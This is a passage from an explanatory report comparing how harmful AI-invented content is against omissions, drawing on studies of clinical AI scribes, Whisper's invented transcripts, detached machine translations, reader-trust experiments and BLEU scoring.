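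It is unclear whether reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, add more or less unsupported content than other models when they summarise. Training a model to reason differs from prompting an ordinary model to do so. Developers also build reasoning models with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the final stage in the table of training stages. That stage changed the faithfulness gap only slightly, but the models in the table were not reasoning models. Zhu and colleagues left reasoning models out of their study and warned that they might score interviews better but also hallucinate more. A direct test would have the same model summarise ordinary documents with and without reasoning, and count additions separately from other errors.

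## How clinicians grade additions against omissions and other errors

Reiter ranks additions as worse than omissions mainly because readers cannot notice additions. In medicine, several teams have tested this ranking more directly by asking clinicians how much harm each error in a machine-written note could do if left uncorrected. In three studies of recorded consultations, a hallucination was 2 to 3.5 times as likely to be serious as an omission. But omissions were so much more common that serious omissions outnumbered serious hallucinations in two of the three studies.

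Few studies grade errors by their risk to patients. Bednarczyk (2026), in *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models*, reviewed 32 studies of clinical summarisation. Half of them analysed errors, which they defined in widely varying ways, but only one explicitly analysed the risk to patients.

Clinical studies often use "hallucination" for both additions and contradictions. The word has that wider meaning here unless a study separates the two.

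### Major and minor errors in 450 notes

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each with notes of 25 general-practice consultations, most of them mock. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the notes from a transcript, with different instructions each time. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note for sentences that the transcript did not support, and for relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note. They labelled an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A clinician with more than 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

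| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

There were nine omissions for every hallucination. The hallucination rate (1.47%) is a share of note sentences, and the omission rate (3.45%) is a share of transcript sentences. A transcript is almost four times as long as its note, so the omission rate is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate.

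Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of a single error, since 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But across all the notes, there were 3.4 major omissions for every major hallucination. Major hallucinations would therefore account for more total expected harm than major omissions only if each did more than 3.4 times as much harm. Counting minor errors would add more harm from omissions than from hallucinations, because there were 1,426 minor omissions and 107 minor hallucinations.

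The omission count may be somewhat too high because Asgari and colleagues counted sentences rather than facts, and a patient can spread one fact over several sentences. But each important missing fact would have to take up 3.4 sentences on average to close the gap.

The hallucinations were of four types, which correspond only roughly to additions and contradictions.

| Type | Number | Example | Relation to the source |
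|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 (43%) | The plan includes an urgent referral to an emergency department that nobody mentioned (major) | Addition |
| Negation | 56 (29%) | The note reports no other significant symptoms, but the patient had mentioned tiredness and feeling hot (major) | Contradiction |
| Contextual | 33 (17%) | The note says a cough began two weeks ago, but it had lasted more than three (minor) | Often a contradiction |
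| Causality | 20 (10%) | The note calls chest pain "possibly stress related", a link the doctor never made (major) | Addition |

Fabrications and invented causes made up 102 of the 191 hallucinations, so only about half were additions. Even if all 84 major hallucinations had been additions, major omissions would still outnumber them.

Major hallucinations were most common in the note's plan section. Colleagues and patients may act directly on what they read there, which helps explain why so many hallucinations were major. Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about negations, because someone who reads only the note may be unable to tell what the patient said.

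They also graded risk with a matrix that combines an error's likelihood with its consequences, which is a coarse way of multiplying frequency by severity. The consequences range from minor upset to the death of several patients. The middle category of likelihood covers errors that occur in 10% to 60% of notes, so two errors can receive the same grade even if one is six times as common as the other.

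All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes, and two of them reviewed all the annotations and scored the safety risks. The company benefits from low error rates, but it has no obvious reason to make omissions look more or less serious than hallucinations.

### How instructions change the balance

The overall figures average over good and bad prompts. Four of the experiments show how much the results varied. Each row covers 25 notes.

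| Experiment | Method | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Prompt with separate parts for the task, template and style | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 5 | Model first lists the facts, then writes the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 8 | As in 3, but with a new template and more detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 11 | Model fills in the fields of a structured record | 2 | 0 | 54 |

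The prompt in experiment 3 told GPT-4 that every decision was a matter of life or death and that it must not add anything absent from the transcript. The notes still contained four major hallucinations. The prompt in experiment 8 kept the ban on additions but dropped the life-or-death warning. It asked for all important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and allowed the model to list a problem's status as "unknown".

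In experiment 5, the model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. This extra step was meant to make the notes more precise, but major hallucinations rose from 4 in experiment 3 to 25, minor ones rose from 5 to 29, and omissions also increased. A likely reason is that the second step no longer used the transcript, so any mistake in the list of facts passed into the note. Huidrom and colleagues' data-to-text system had a similar weakness in its planning step.

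This experiment alone produced 30% of the major hallucinations. Without it, there would be 59 major hallucinations (43% of all hallucinations) and 239 major omissions (16% of all omissions), so major omissions would still outnumber major hallucinations.

However, instructions can reverse the order. Experiment 6, an early version of the structured record, produced 61 major omissions. After three rounds of changes to the prompt, experiment 11 produced none, and its only major errors were two hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues compared prompts on the same 25 consultations, so the later prompts may work better on those than on new ones. With so few notes, the difference between one major hallucination and two is also meaningless.

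In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves from the transcripts. Their notes had slightly more major hallucinations than GPT-4's notes in experiment 8, but fewer omissions. The 450 notes include these, so the overall rates are not for GPT-4 alone.

### Severity ratings in outpatient clinics

A pilot at the University of California, Davis, used real visits and a finer severity scale. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians who volunteered to use an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians assessed 356 of them. For each type of error, they recorded whether the draft contained it and rated its severity from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm).

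Besides hallucinations and omissions, the survey asked about accidental inclusions, which are things someone said during the visit that the scribe attributed to the wrong person or should have left out. The averages and sums in the table are calculated from the published ratings.

| Error | Notes affected | Mean severity | Rated 4 or 5 | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 41 | 2.7 | 9 (22%) | 109 |
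| Accidental inclusion | 33 | 2.2 | 5 (15%) | 74 |
| Omission | 64 | 2.0 | 7 (11%) | 129 |

Hallucinations were again more severe on average than omissions. This time there were also more serious hallucinations (nine) than serious omissions (seven). Omissions still had the highest total severity because there were many mild ones.

A t-test on the ratings suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in mean severity between hallucinations and omissions (p < 0.01), although the test doesn't account for each physician having rated several notes. The difference in the share of serious errors and a lead of nine to seven could both easily be due to chance.

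The survey's definitions probably widened the gap in severity. A statement counted as a hallucination only if it was inaccurate and had not been discussed, which excluded many harmless additions that happened to be true. An omission was anything the physician would have included in a note written without the scribe, which included many harmless omissions, such as matters of personal style.

Taylor and colleagues also appear to have grouped errors rated 0 with notes that had no error. One of their examples of a 0 rating is advice about substance abuse that the clinician never gave. Including errors rated 0 would lower the mean severity of hallucinations, and probably of the other errors too.

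The examples at the top of the scale include both invented and missing content. A note that wrongly included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain received a 4, as did one that left out the patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication. A note that left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed received a 5.

The physicians assessed notes of their own visits, usually on the same day, and did not compare them with recordings. They may have missed omissions in particular, because a physician who has forgotten a patient's remark will not notice that it is missing, whereas an invented statement is visible in the note. One physician might also rate an error 2 that another would rate 4, and nobody rated the notes a second time.

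### How much worse is a severe error?

Adding up the ratings treats one error of severity 5 as equal to five errors of severity 1. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, argue that harm increases faster than this. They graded errors from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal) and, besides a simple sum, calculated an exponential score:

impact = eʷ − e

Here w is the severity grade and e is about 2.718. A grade of 1 scores 0, a 2 scores about 5, a 3 scores 17, a 4 scores 52 and a 5 scores 146. A fatal error (grade 5) therefore counts 31 times as much as a negligible one (grade 2).

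If we apply this formula to the Davis ratings, hallucinations score about 1,040 and omissions about 930, whereas omissions score higher in the simple sum. The two studies define their grades differently, so these scores only illustrate how much the ranking depends on the weights. We can't tell from the ratings whether omissions or hallucinations had more potential for harm in the Davis notes, because that depends on how many mild errors are as bad as one severe error.

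Draper and colleagues used the formula to compare seven commercial scribes. Actors performed eight consultations based on scenarios that clinicians had checked, and each scribe summarised all eight recordings. Four doctors graded every error, and the researchers averaged the four grades. Unlike Asgari and colleagues, they separated statements with no basis in the recording from statements that contradicted it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

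| Error | Number | Average grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (no basis in the recording) | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| Factual inaccuracy (contradicts the recording) | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Omission | 171 | 9 (5%) |

Omissions made up 60% of the severe errors, but a hallucination was about three and a half times as likely to be severe as an omission. The same pattern appeared in Asgari and colleagues' notes. Additions and contradictions were about equally likely to be severe, which does not support Reiter's view that contradictions are worse. But the study had only three severe errors of each kind, too few to detect a moderate difference.

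The boundary between the two categories was also uncertain. One example of a hallucination is a non-smoker recorded as a pipe smoker, which would be a contradiction if the patient had said he did not smoke.

Some of the additions were plausible guesses. Four of the seven scribes each suggested one diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed, all in the consultation about prostate problems. The diagnosis was usually benign prostatic hyperplasia, a common non-cancerous enlargement of the prostate. The scribes' errors are therefore not independent, and different scenarios might have produced more such guesses, or none.

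### Summaries of written records

Two studies from the University of California, San Francisco, tested models on summarising written records instead of conversations. In both, omissions were more harmful than additions, even per error.

For the first, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise physicians' notes on 100 emergency visits. They counted an incorrect statement as a hallucination if the correct information did not appear in the note, and as an inaccuracy if it did. An emergency physician then graded the potential harm of each error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The sums in the last column are calculated from the counts and averages.

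| Error | Number | Mean harm | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 48 | 0.42 | 20 |
| Inaccuracy | 10 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Omission | 64 | 0.67 | 43 |

The hallucinations were mild partly because of their content. In 15 cases, GPT-4 filled a gap left where identifying information had been removed from the notes. Another 24 concerned follow-up care or advice about when to return to the hospital. Williams and colleagues thought these instructions were often appropriate for the patient, even though the physician's note did not mention them.

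Even so, one summary mentioned follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that was not in the original note, and a family doctor might assume that somebody had arranged the appointments.

The most harmful error in the study was nevertheless a hallucination, with a score of 6. GPT-4 filled a gap in the note with a diagnosis of vertigo probably due to a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. A hospital that used its own complete notes would not have this kind of gap. Two omissions scored 4. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the emergency stroke procedure, and the other left out an eye pressure measurement.

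The second study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, used the same scale to grade summaries by physicians and by GPT-4 Turbo. Two hospital physicians checked each pair of summaries. The model's summaries had slightly fewer additions than the physician-written ones but about twice as many omissions.

| Error | Mean harm, physicians' summaries | Mean harm, model's summaries |
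|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inaccuracy | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Omission | 1.74 | 1.65 |
| All errors | 1.34 | 1.35 |

On average, an error by the model was no more harmful than an error by a physician. But the model made more errors, 2.91 per summary against 1.82, so its harm scores add up to about 3.9 points per summary, compared with 2.4 for the physicians. The reviewers also rated the model's summaries as more harmful when they graded each summary as a whole (0.84 against 0.36), although both averages were very low.

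Ten of the eleven most serious errors in these summaries, those that scored 4 or more, were omissions, and none was a hallucination. The model made six of these errors (five omissions and one inaccuracy), and physicians made five (all omissions).

It is unclear why omissions were worse here than in the consultation notes. This may be because clinicians had already chosen what to write in the records, so each fact was more likely to matter than a remark in a conversation. The method could also explain part of the difference, since both studies come from the same university and use the same scale.

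A small Japanese study of written records found the opposite. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, used Asgari and colleagues' categories to check 11 machine-written summaries for patients leaving rehabilitation. They found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one omission, also major. Five of the six fabrications were major, including conditions the patient did not have and diagnoses inferred from symptoms. Most of the other hallucinations presented outdated information as current, such as an earlier assessment of how much help a patient needed.

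Six fabrications are too few for a reliable percentage. Nakano and Imura were also the only raters, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The lack of omissions may reflect their method, which was to compare each statement in a summary with the patient's records. This works well for finding unsupported statements but can easily miss facts that the summary leaves out.

### Comparing the gradings

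The table compares the six studies, using each study's own threshold for a serious error. Of the discharge summaries from San Francisco, it includes only those the model generated.

| Study | Threshold | Serious hallucinations | Serious omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Could change diagnosis or treatment | 84 of 191 (44%) | 286 of 1,712 (17%) |
| Taylor and colleagues | 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 | 9 of 41 (22%) | 7 of 64 (11%) |
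| Draper and colleagues | 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3 of 16 (19%) | 9 of 171 (5%) |
| Williams and colleagues | 4 on a scale from 0 to 7 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 2 of 64 (3%) |
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | 4 on a scale from 0 to 7 | 0 of 23 | 5 of 175 (3%) |
| Nakano and Imura | Could cause problems in patient management | 10 of 19 (53%) | 1 of 1 |

The percentages can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies grade severity differently. On the scale from 0 to 7, a 4 means potential for permanent harm, whereas Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change a patient's treatment. The last row is weak evidence because its sample is small and its search for omissions is uncertain.

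In four of the six studies, serious omissions outnumbered serious hallucinations. A single hallucination was more likely to be serious than a single omission in all three studies of consultations, but not in the two studies from San Francisco. No study supports ranking every addition as worse than every omission, since clinicians graded many additions as harmless and some omissions as dangerous.

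Omissions were also common in other tests of scribes, but the proportions of omissions and additions varied by product. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of another's, while additions made up 4% and 11%. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* found that omissions averaged 76% of errors across five products.

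*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that longer notes tended to have fewer omissions but more errors of commission, a category that covers wrong and unsupported content. Most of the drop in omissions came from switching to a larger model that wrote longer notes. Errors of commission remained a small part of the total, so the longer notes had fewer errors overall, but clinicians had more text to check.

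Most of the systems in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer errors of either kind, so the error rates are more likely to be out of date than the judgements of how much harm a particular error could do. If developers reduce omissions faster than additions, as happened between experiments 6 and 11, additions could eventually cause most of the remaining harm.

### Errors that remain after checking

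These grades don't account for the chance that a reader will catch the error. Reiter thinks readers are more likely to catch omissions. Even if readers caught none of the major hallucinations in the notes Asgari and colleagues studied, they would have to catch more than 70% of the major omissions before more major hallucinations than major omissions remained.

A physician who has just seen the patient may spot an invented statement in the note more easily than a missing one. A colleague who reads the note a month later has no memory of the visit and may miss both kinds of error. Reiter's argument applies better to the colleague's situation than to the physician's.

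In the Davis pilot, among 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes exactly as the scribe had written them. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 2% to 69% of the words. Many of the unedited notes may have needed no correction, since 68% of the notes in the separate quality assessment had no reported problem. The editing data do not distinguish between removing an invented statement, adding a missing one and changing the style, so they cannot show which kind of error physicians catch more often.

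## Invented speech and invented translation

Clinicians can disagree about what belongs in a consultation note because it leaves things out on purpose, whereas a transcript or translation should convey everything in the source and nothing else. Anyone who has both versions can spot an addition immediately. But most people read a transcript because they did not hear the recording, or a translation because they cannot read the original. These tasks are therefore a good test of Reiter's argument that readers cannot protect themselves against fluent inventions.

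### Sentences nobody spoke

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 recordings through it in April and May 2023. The recordings averaged 10 seconds and came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

Whisper often invented different text each time it transcribed the same recording, so the researchers transcribed every recording twice and looked for differences. In one recording, someone says to pick the bread and peanut butter. One transcript continues with softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the other with sticks dipped in egg wash. The researchers checked the suspicious transcripts by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 recordings (1.4%), or nearly five per hour of audio. The true rate was probably higher, because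 this method misses any text that Whisper invented identically both times.

Koenecke and colleagues considered 38% of the 312 affected transcripts harmful. In 19%, Whisper had added violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. In 13%, it had made up names, relationships or illnesses, and in 8% it had added thanks to viewers, website links or other language that made the speaker sound like a broadcaster. These categories are based on the kind of content rather than its consequences, so the percentages are not comparable with the severity grades clinicians gave to errors in medical notes.

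Long pauses seem to make inventions more likely. On average, 41% of a recording contained no speech when the speaker had aphasia, compared with 15% for other speakers. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. In a statistical model that also accounts for age, number of words and other factors, going from 15% to 41% without speech raises the odds of an invention by 28%. *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model and reports an increase of 74%.

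OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings in December, Whisper invented text in only 12.

### Comparison with other services

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but they had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, and another service might fail on different ones. Even if the sample had been random, finding no inventions in 187 recordings would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.6%, which is higher than Whisper's.

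Mei and colleagues ran a broader test of all six services on 6,185 recordings from the same collection. They again found inventions only in Whisper's transcripts. They confirmed inventions in 56 recordings, or 0.9%, which is a minimum because people reviewed only 1,198 recordings by hand.

They also measured the usual score for speech recognition, the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

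The table shows how much higher each service's rate was than that of Rev AI, the most accurate service, after adjusting for differences between speakers and recordings.

| Service | Word error rate above Rev AI's | Inventions found |
|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | – | no |
| Google Chirp | 1.6 points | no |
| OpenAI Whisper | 2.9 points | yes |
| Amazon | 4.6 points | no |
| AssemblyAI | 4.8 points | no |
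| Microsoft | 6.9 points | no |

Whisper therefore made fewer word errors than three services that did not seem to invent anything. Someone who chose a service by word error rate alone would not know that Whisper had invented speech.

Word error rate does not distinguish invented words from misheard ones, because it counts every error equally. In one recording, a speaker retelling a story used 20 words to describe a father who wants to rescue a cat from a tree. Whisper added "That's my daughter" to the transcript. Those three words give an error rate of 15%, the same as three misheard words would.

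Koenecke and colleagues argue that an invented sentence is worse than a misheard word. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker meant "orchestra violins", but an invented quotation can permanently change the reader's opinion of the speaker. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it on readers.

### Writing through silence

Whisper's encoder turns audio into numbers, and its decoder writes the text one token at a time, as other language models do. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that when the audio provides little evidence, the decoder relies on what it learned about text in training. To write nothing, it has to choose the token that ends the transcript before writing any words, which it had little practice doing in training. It may therefore invent text for silent audio, much as a model may invent a value for an empty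 field in a restaurant record.

Other recognisers tie their output more closely to the audio. One common method, connectionist temporal classification, cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and labels each slice with a letter or a blank. It then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. This example uses invented slices and shows each blank as a dash.

| Audio | Labels | Output |
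|---|---|---|
| Someone says "cat" | c c – a a – t | cat |
| Someone says "cat" indistinctly | c c – a – – p | cap |
| Silence | – – – – – – – | (nothing) |

These speech recognisers need a separate slice of audio for each letter. Noise can produce stray letters or words, but inventing a whole sentence would require a long run of slices that each happen to resemble the right sound. Their errors are therefore mostly garbled or missing words. Many also use a separate language model to choose between similar-sounding word sequences, which can turn a garbled word into a plausible but wrong one.

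Koenecke and colleagues suspected that Whisper's competitors relied less on generative language models, but did not examine how those services worked. We therefore do not know whether this explains the difference between them and Whisper.

Newer speech recognisers often contain a large language model, and some of them, including ones not made by OpenAI, write text when nobody is speaking. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper model, tested several recognisers on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25% of the files, Funasr-ASR for 29% and a retrained version of Qwen2-Audio for 36%. The paper's own system, which learns to recognise when the audio is uncertain, did so for 4.5%.

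### Recent rates and fixes

Whisper's large-v3 version alone is still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on audio without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. The table compares large-v3 with a smaller Whisper model adapted for Malay, whose developers had added non-speech audio to the training data.

| | Whisper large-v3 | Malay adaptation |
|---|---|---|
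| Wrote words during silence (42 clips) | 62% | 17% |
| Wrote words during music (600 clips) | 97% | 31% |
| Wrote words during other sounds (1,168 clips) | 90% | 9% |
| Recovered phrases that someone really said | 70% | 41% |
| Word error rate on clearly read English | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The Malay adaptation invents much less speech but also misses more real speech. Zolkepli thinks it learned to write less in general, rather than to recognise silence. But its specialisation in Malay probably accounts for some of the loss in English.

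To avoid this trade-off, Zolkepli collected phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as thanks to viewers, and generated recordings of them with a speech synthesiser. The training data then contained the same phrases both as spoken words to transcribe and as inventions to suppress. The best model wrote words for only one of the 42 silent clips, compared with 26 for the original large-v3, and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. But on real recordings without voices, it still wrote words 48% of the time.

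The spoken phrases themselves seem to have helped. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included these phrases. Including them reduced invented speech on real recordings without voices in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of real speech in 32.

Other fixes leave most of Whisper unchanged. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) targets the attention heads responsible for inventions, and reports over 80% fewer inventions on non-speech audio with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjust the encoder's internal state while it runs in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). This reduced large-v3's rate of invention on non-speech audio from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

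Developers can also delete known invented phrases after transcription. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of the most common ones for this purpose, but such a filter could also delete the words of a speaker who actually thanked the viewers.

The rates depend heavily on the test. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the study that compiled the list found large-v3 wrote text for 40% of non-speech clips, compared with the 87% that Aparin and colleagues started from. Zolkepli's own figure for the non-speech clips rises to 100% if a single full stop counts as output.

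These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because people mostly transcribe speech. Zolkepli also searched existing audio collections for clips whose transcripts contained long repetitions or words where a voice detector found no speech. These made up 55% of clips from noisy YouTube audio, but only 0.4% from business conference calls and 0.05% from parliamentary speeches. The search would have missed most inventions like those Koenecke and colleagues found, which followed real speech.

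### Translations detached from their source

Translation systems can also produce text unrelated to their source. In one test, a Chinese sentence said that crow parents teach their children such skills. A neural system translated it as "I'm afraid I'm not going to have to go to bed." Researchers call such output detached. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) distinguishes strongly and fully detached translations from oscillatory ones, which keep repeating a phrase. A detached translation usually omits source content as well as adding new content, as this one does, so we cannot attribute all of the harm to the invented content.

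In 2018, Lee and colleagues devised a test for invented translation that makes a small change to the input and checks whether a good translation becomes unrelated to the source. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used a variant that inserts a meaningless token at the start of the translation. The model counts as hallucinating if its BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 100, is at least 20 without the token and at most 3 with it. In such cases, the model largely ignored the source.

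Noise in the training data is one cause. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) showed that particular kinds of noise can produce both detached and oscillatory translations. XSum has a similar problem, since its journalists' summaries contained facts that the articles lacked.

Translations detached from the source text are rare. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) states that hallucinations are much rarer in translation than in summarisation, possibly because a translator has less freedom in what to write.

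### Weights in professional scoring

Professional evaluators often score translations with Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme in which they mark every error and record its type and severity. Additions, omissions and mistranslations are all types of accuracy error. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used in 2021, a translation loses one point for a minor accuracy error and five for a major one, whatever the type. An error is major if it could confuse or mislead the reader by changing the meaning significantly.

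A misleading addition therefore receives the same penalty as a misleading omission, and five times the penalty of a harmless addition. The highest penalty, 25 points, is for a "non-translation", output so bad that evaluators cannot list its errors separately. The sentence about going to bed might count as one. This scheme is closer to weighing errors by their harm than to Reiter's ranking by type.

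### Neural and statistical systems

Before neural networks, most translation systems were statistical. They assembled translations from phrases found in existing translations, so most of the output corresponded to particular words in the source. Readers could often see when a statistical system had failed. One translated a Farsi sentence about having smarter incentives as "you have the … needed", with two Farsi words left untranslated in the middle.

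*Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019) compared 18 neural systems with 18 statistical ones trained on the same data. Each system translated 1,982 segments of TED talks into English from one of six languages. A program flagged translations that read well but did not preserve the meaning.

Such translations made up less than 2% of every system's output, but they were consistently more common in the neural systems. The gap was largest among systems with low BLEU scores. Training the neural systems further on TED talks reduced the errors, which suggests that they come partly from unfamiliar material.

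The neural systems were still better overall, scoring higher on BLEU than the matching statistical system in all 18 pairs. Choosing a statistical system to avoid fluent errors would have meant accepting more errors of other kinds.

The program probably flagged too many translations, and it did not separate additions from mistranslations and omissions. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) found a similar rate with human ratings. Of 43,911 translated segments from a 2016 competition, 434 (0.99%) were fluent but misleading.

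These systems are too old to show how often current language models invent content when they translate. Fluent inventions still occur, however, and *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) trains language models specifically to avoid them. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of source sentences whose translation scores above a threshold on an automatic detector. The rate depends on the threshold and the detector, so such rates are comparable only if researchers measured them in the same way.

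### What readers notice

Martindale and Carpuat expected misleading translations to damage trust more than clumsy ones, because readers would feel deceived when they learned the truth. They tested this on 89 people, who each read five translations and rated their trust in the system. After each one, they saw a human translation of the same text. The fourth translation was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but wrong for the third.

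The clumsy translation reduced average trust from 3.50 to 2.31, but trust recovered after the next good translation. The misleading one reduced trust by only 0.21, which could be due to chance. Each group saw only one example, and some people may not have noticed that the human translation had a different meaning.

Clumsy text can also misinform. Among readers who understood all the good translations, half chose the wrong one of two descriptions of what the clumsy translation meant, which is no better than guessing. Unlike readers of a fluent error, they had some warning from the clumsy wording.

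In *Machine Translation Believability* (2021), Martindale, Duh and Carpuat asked 63 professional translators to rate how likely translations were to match originals they were not shown. The translators believed 93% of the fluent translations and 10% of the clumsy ones. This partly reflects good judgement, because fluent translations were also more often accurate. However, they also believed about 22% of the inaccurate translations. They doubted at least one fluent translation, which read "we need a human body. we should eat it."

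A larger experiment tested whether such errors change what people do. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, gave 452 museum visitors Spanish messages with English translations and asked which of two pictures each message described. Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but not changes in meaning, while those with none did not reliably notice either.

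After each choice, the visitors learned whether they had been right. At the end, they rated how willing they were to use the translator again on a five-point scale.

| Errors that the visitors saw | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|
| Clumsy wording that did not affect the choice | 2.81 |
| Wrong meaning that affected the choice | 2.90 |
| Wrong meaning that did not affect the choice | 3.00 |

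The differences are small, but the last score was significantly higher than the other two. Clumsy wording seems to reduce trust even when it does no harm, while a fluent error seems to reduce it only if people learn that it misled them, which they often don't outside an experiment.

Older rule-based systems can help people catch fluent errors in neural translations. In *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, Martindale and Carpuat (2025) had 26 intelligence analysts use machine translation to look for relevant comments on Persian news sites. Adding rule-based output to the neural translations helped the analysts identify which countries or groups the comments were about. The rule-based text is hard to read, but every word in it translates specific words in the source. When a Persian word is ambiguous, the system prints both meanings, as in "who/when", while a neural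 system would pick one.

### Additions compared with other fluent errors

These experiments support the claim that a fluent error is more dangerous than a clumsy one of the same size, because readers are less likely to doubt it. They do not show that additions are worse than other fluent errors. The misleading translations in the museum often mistranslated the text rather than adding to it. One turned a statement about stepping on letters and signs into an instruction to write them. A reader who doesn't know Spanish has no more reason to question that instruction than to question an invented sentence.

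Some additions are easier to notice than a plausible mistranslation. In one transcript, Whisper added that a speaker took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". *Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most inventions that occur during speech. A misheard dose or date, however, may look normal.

Additions can also do more harm because they are larger. A misheard word usually affects one phrase, but Whisper often added whole sentences, and a translation detached from its source replaces everything the author wrote.

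A fair test would compare errors of the same size. Researchers could make three versions of an accurate transcript, one with three invented words added, one with three words replaced by plausible but wrong ones, and one with three words garbled, then ask readers what the speaker said. If the first two versions misled readers equally often and the third misled them less often, the problem would be the fluency of the errors rather than the addition of words.

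## How additions are detected and counted

Researchers have to compare a system's outputs with its inputs, by hand or with a program, to find out how often it adds content. Every method misses some additions, and the rate also depends on whether researchers count words, sentences or whole texts. Two studies can therefore report very different rates for equally reliable systems.

### Word overlap

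BLEU, the score that Reiter criticised in 2018, ignores the source. For each length from one to four words, it takes the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference text. It then combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference text. The table uses Reiter's reference text, "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers", and his false description, but a different correct paraphrase. Punctuation marks count as words.

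| | "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers." | "Cotto, a coffee shop, is near The Bakers." |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 7 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
| Two-word sequences | 5 of 7 | 5 of 10 |
| Three-word sequences | 3 of 6 | 3 of 9 |
| Four-word sequences | 1 of 5 | 1 of 8 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.88 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The false sentence scores higher because it follows the word order of the reference text, while the commas in the paraphrase break up the matching word sequences. Adding a fact that the article lacks can even raise a model's BLEU score if the journalist's reference summary contains the same fact.

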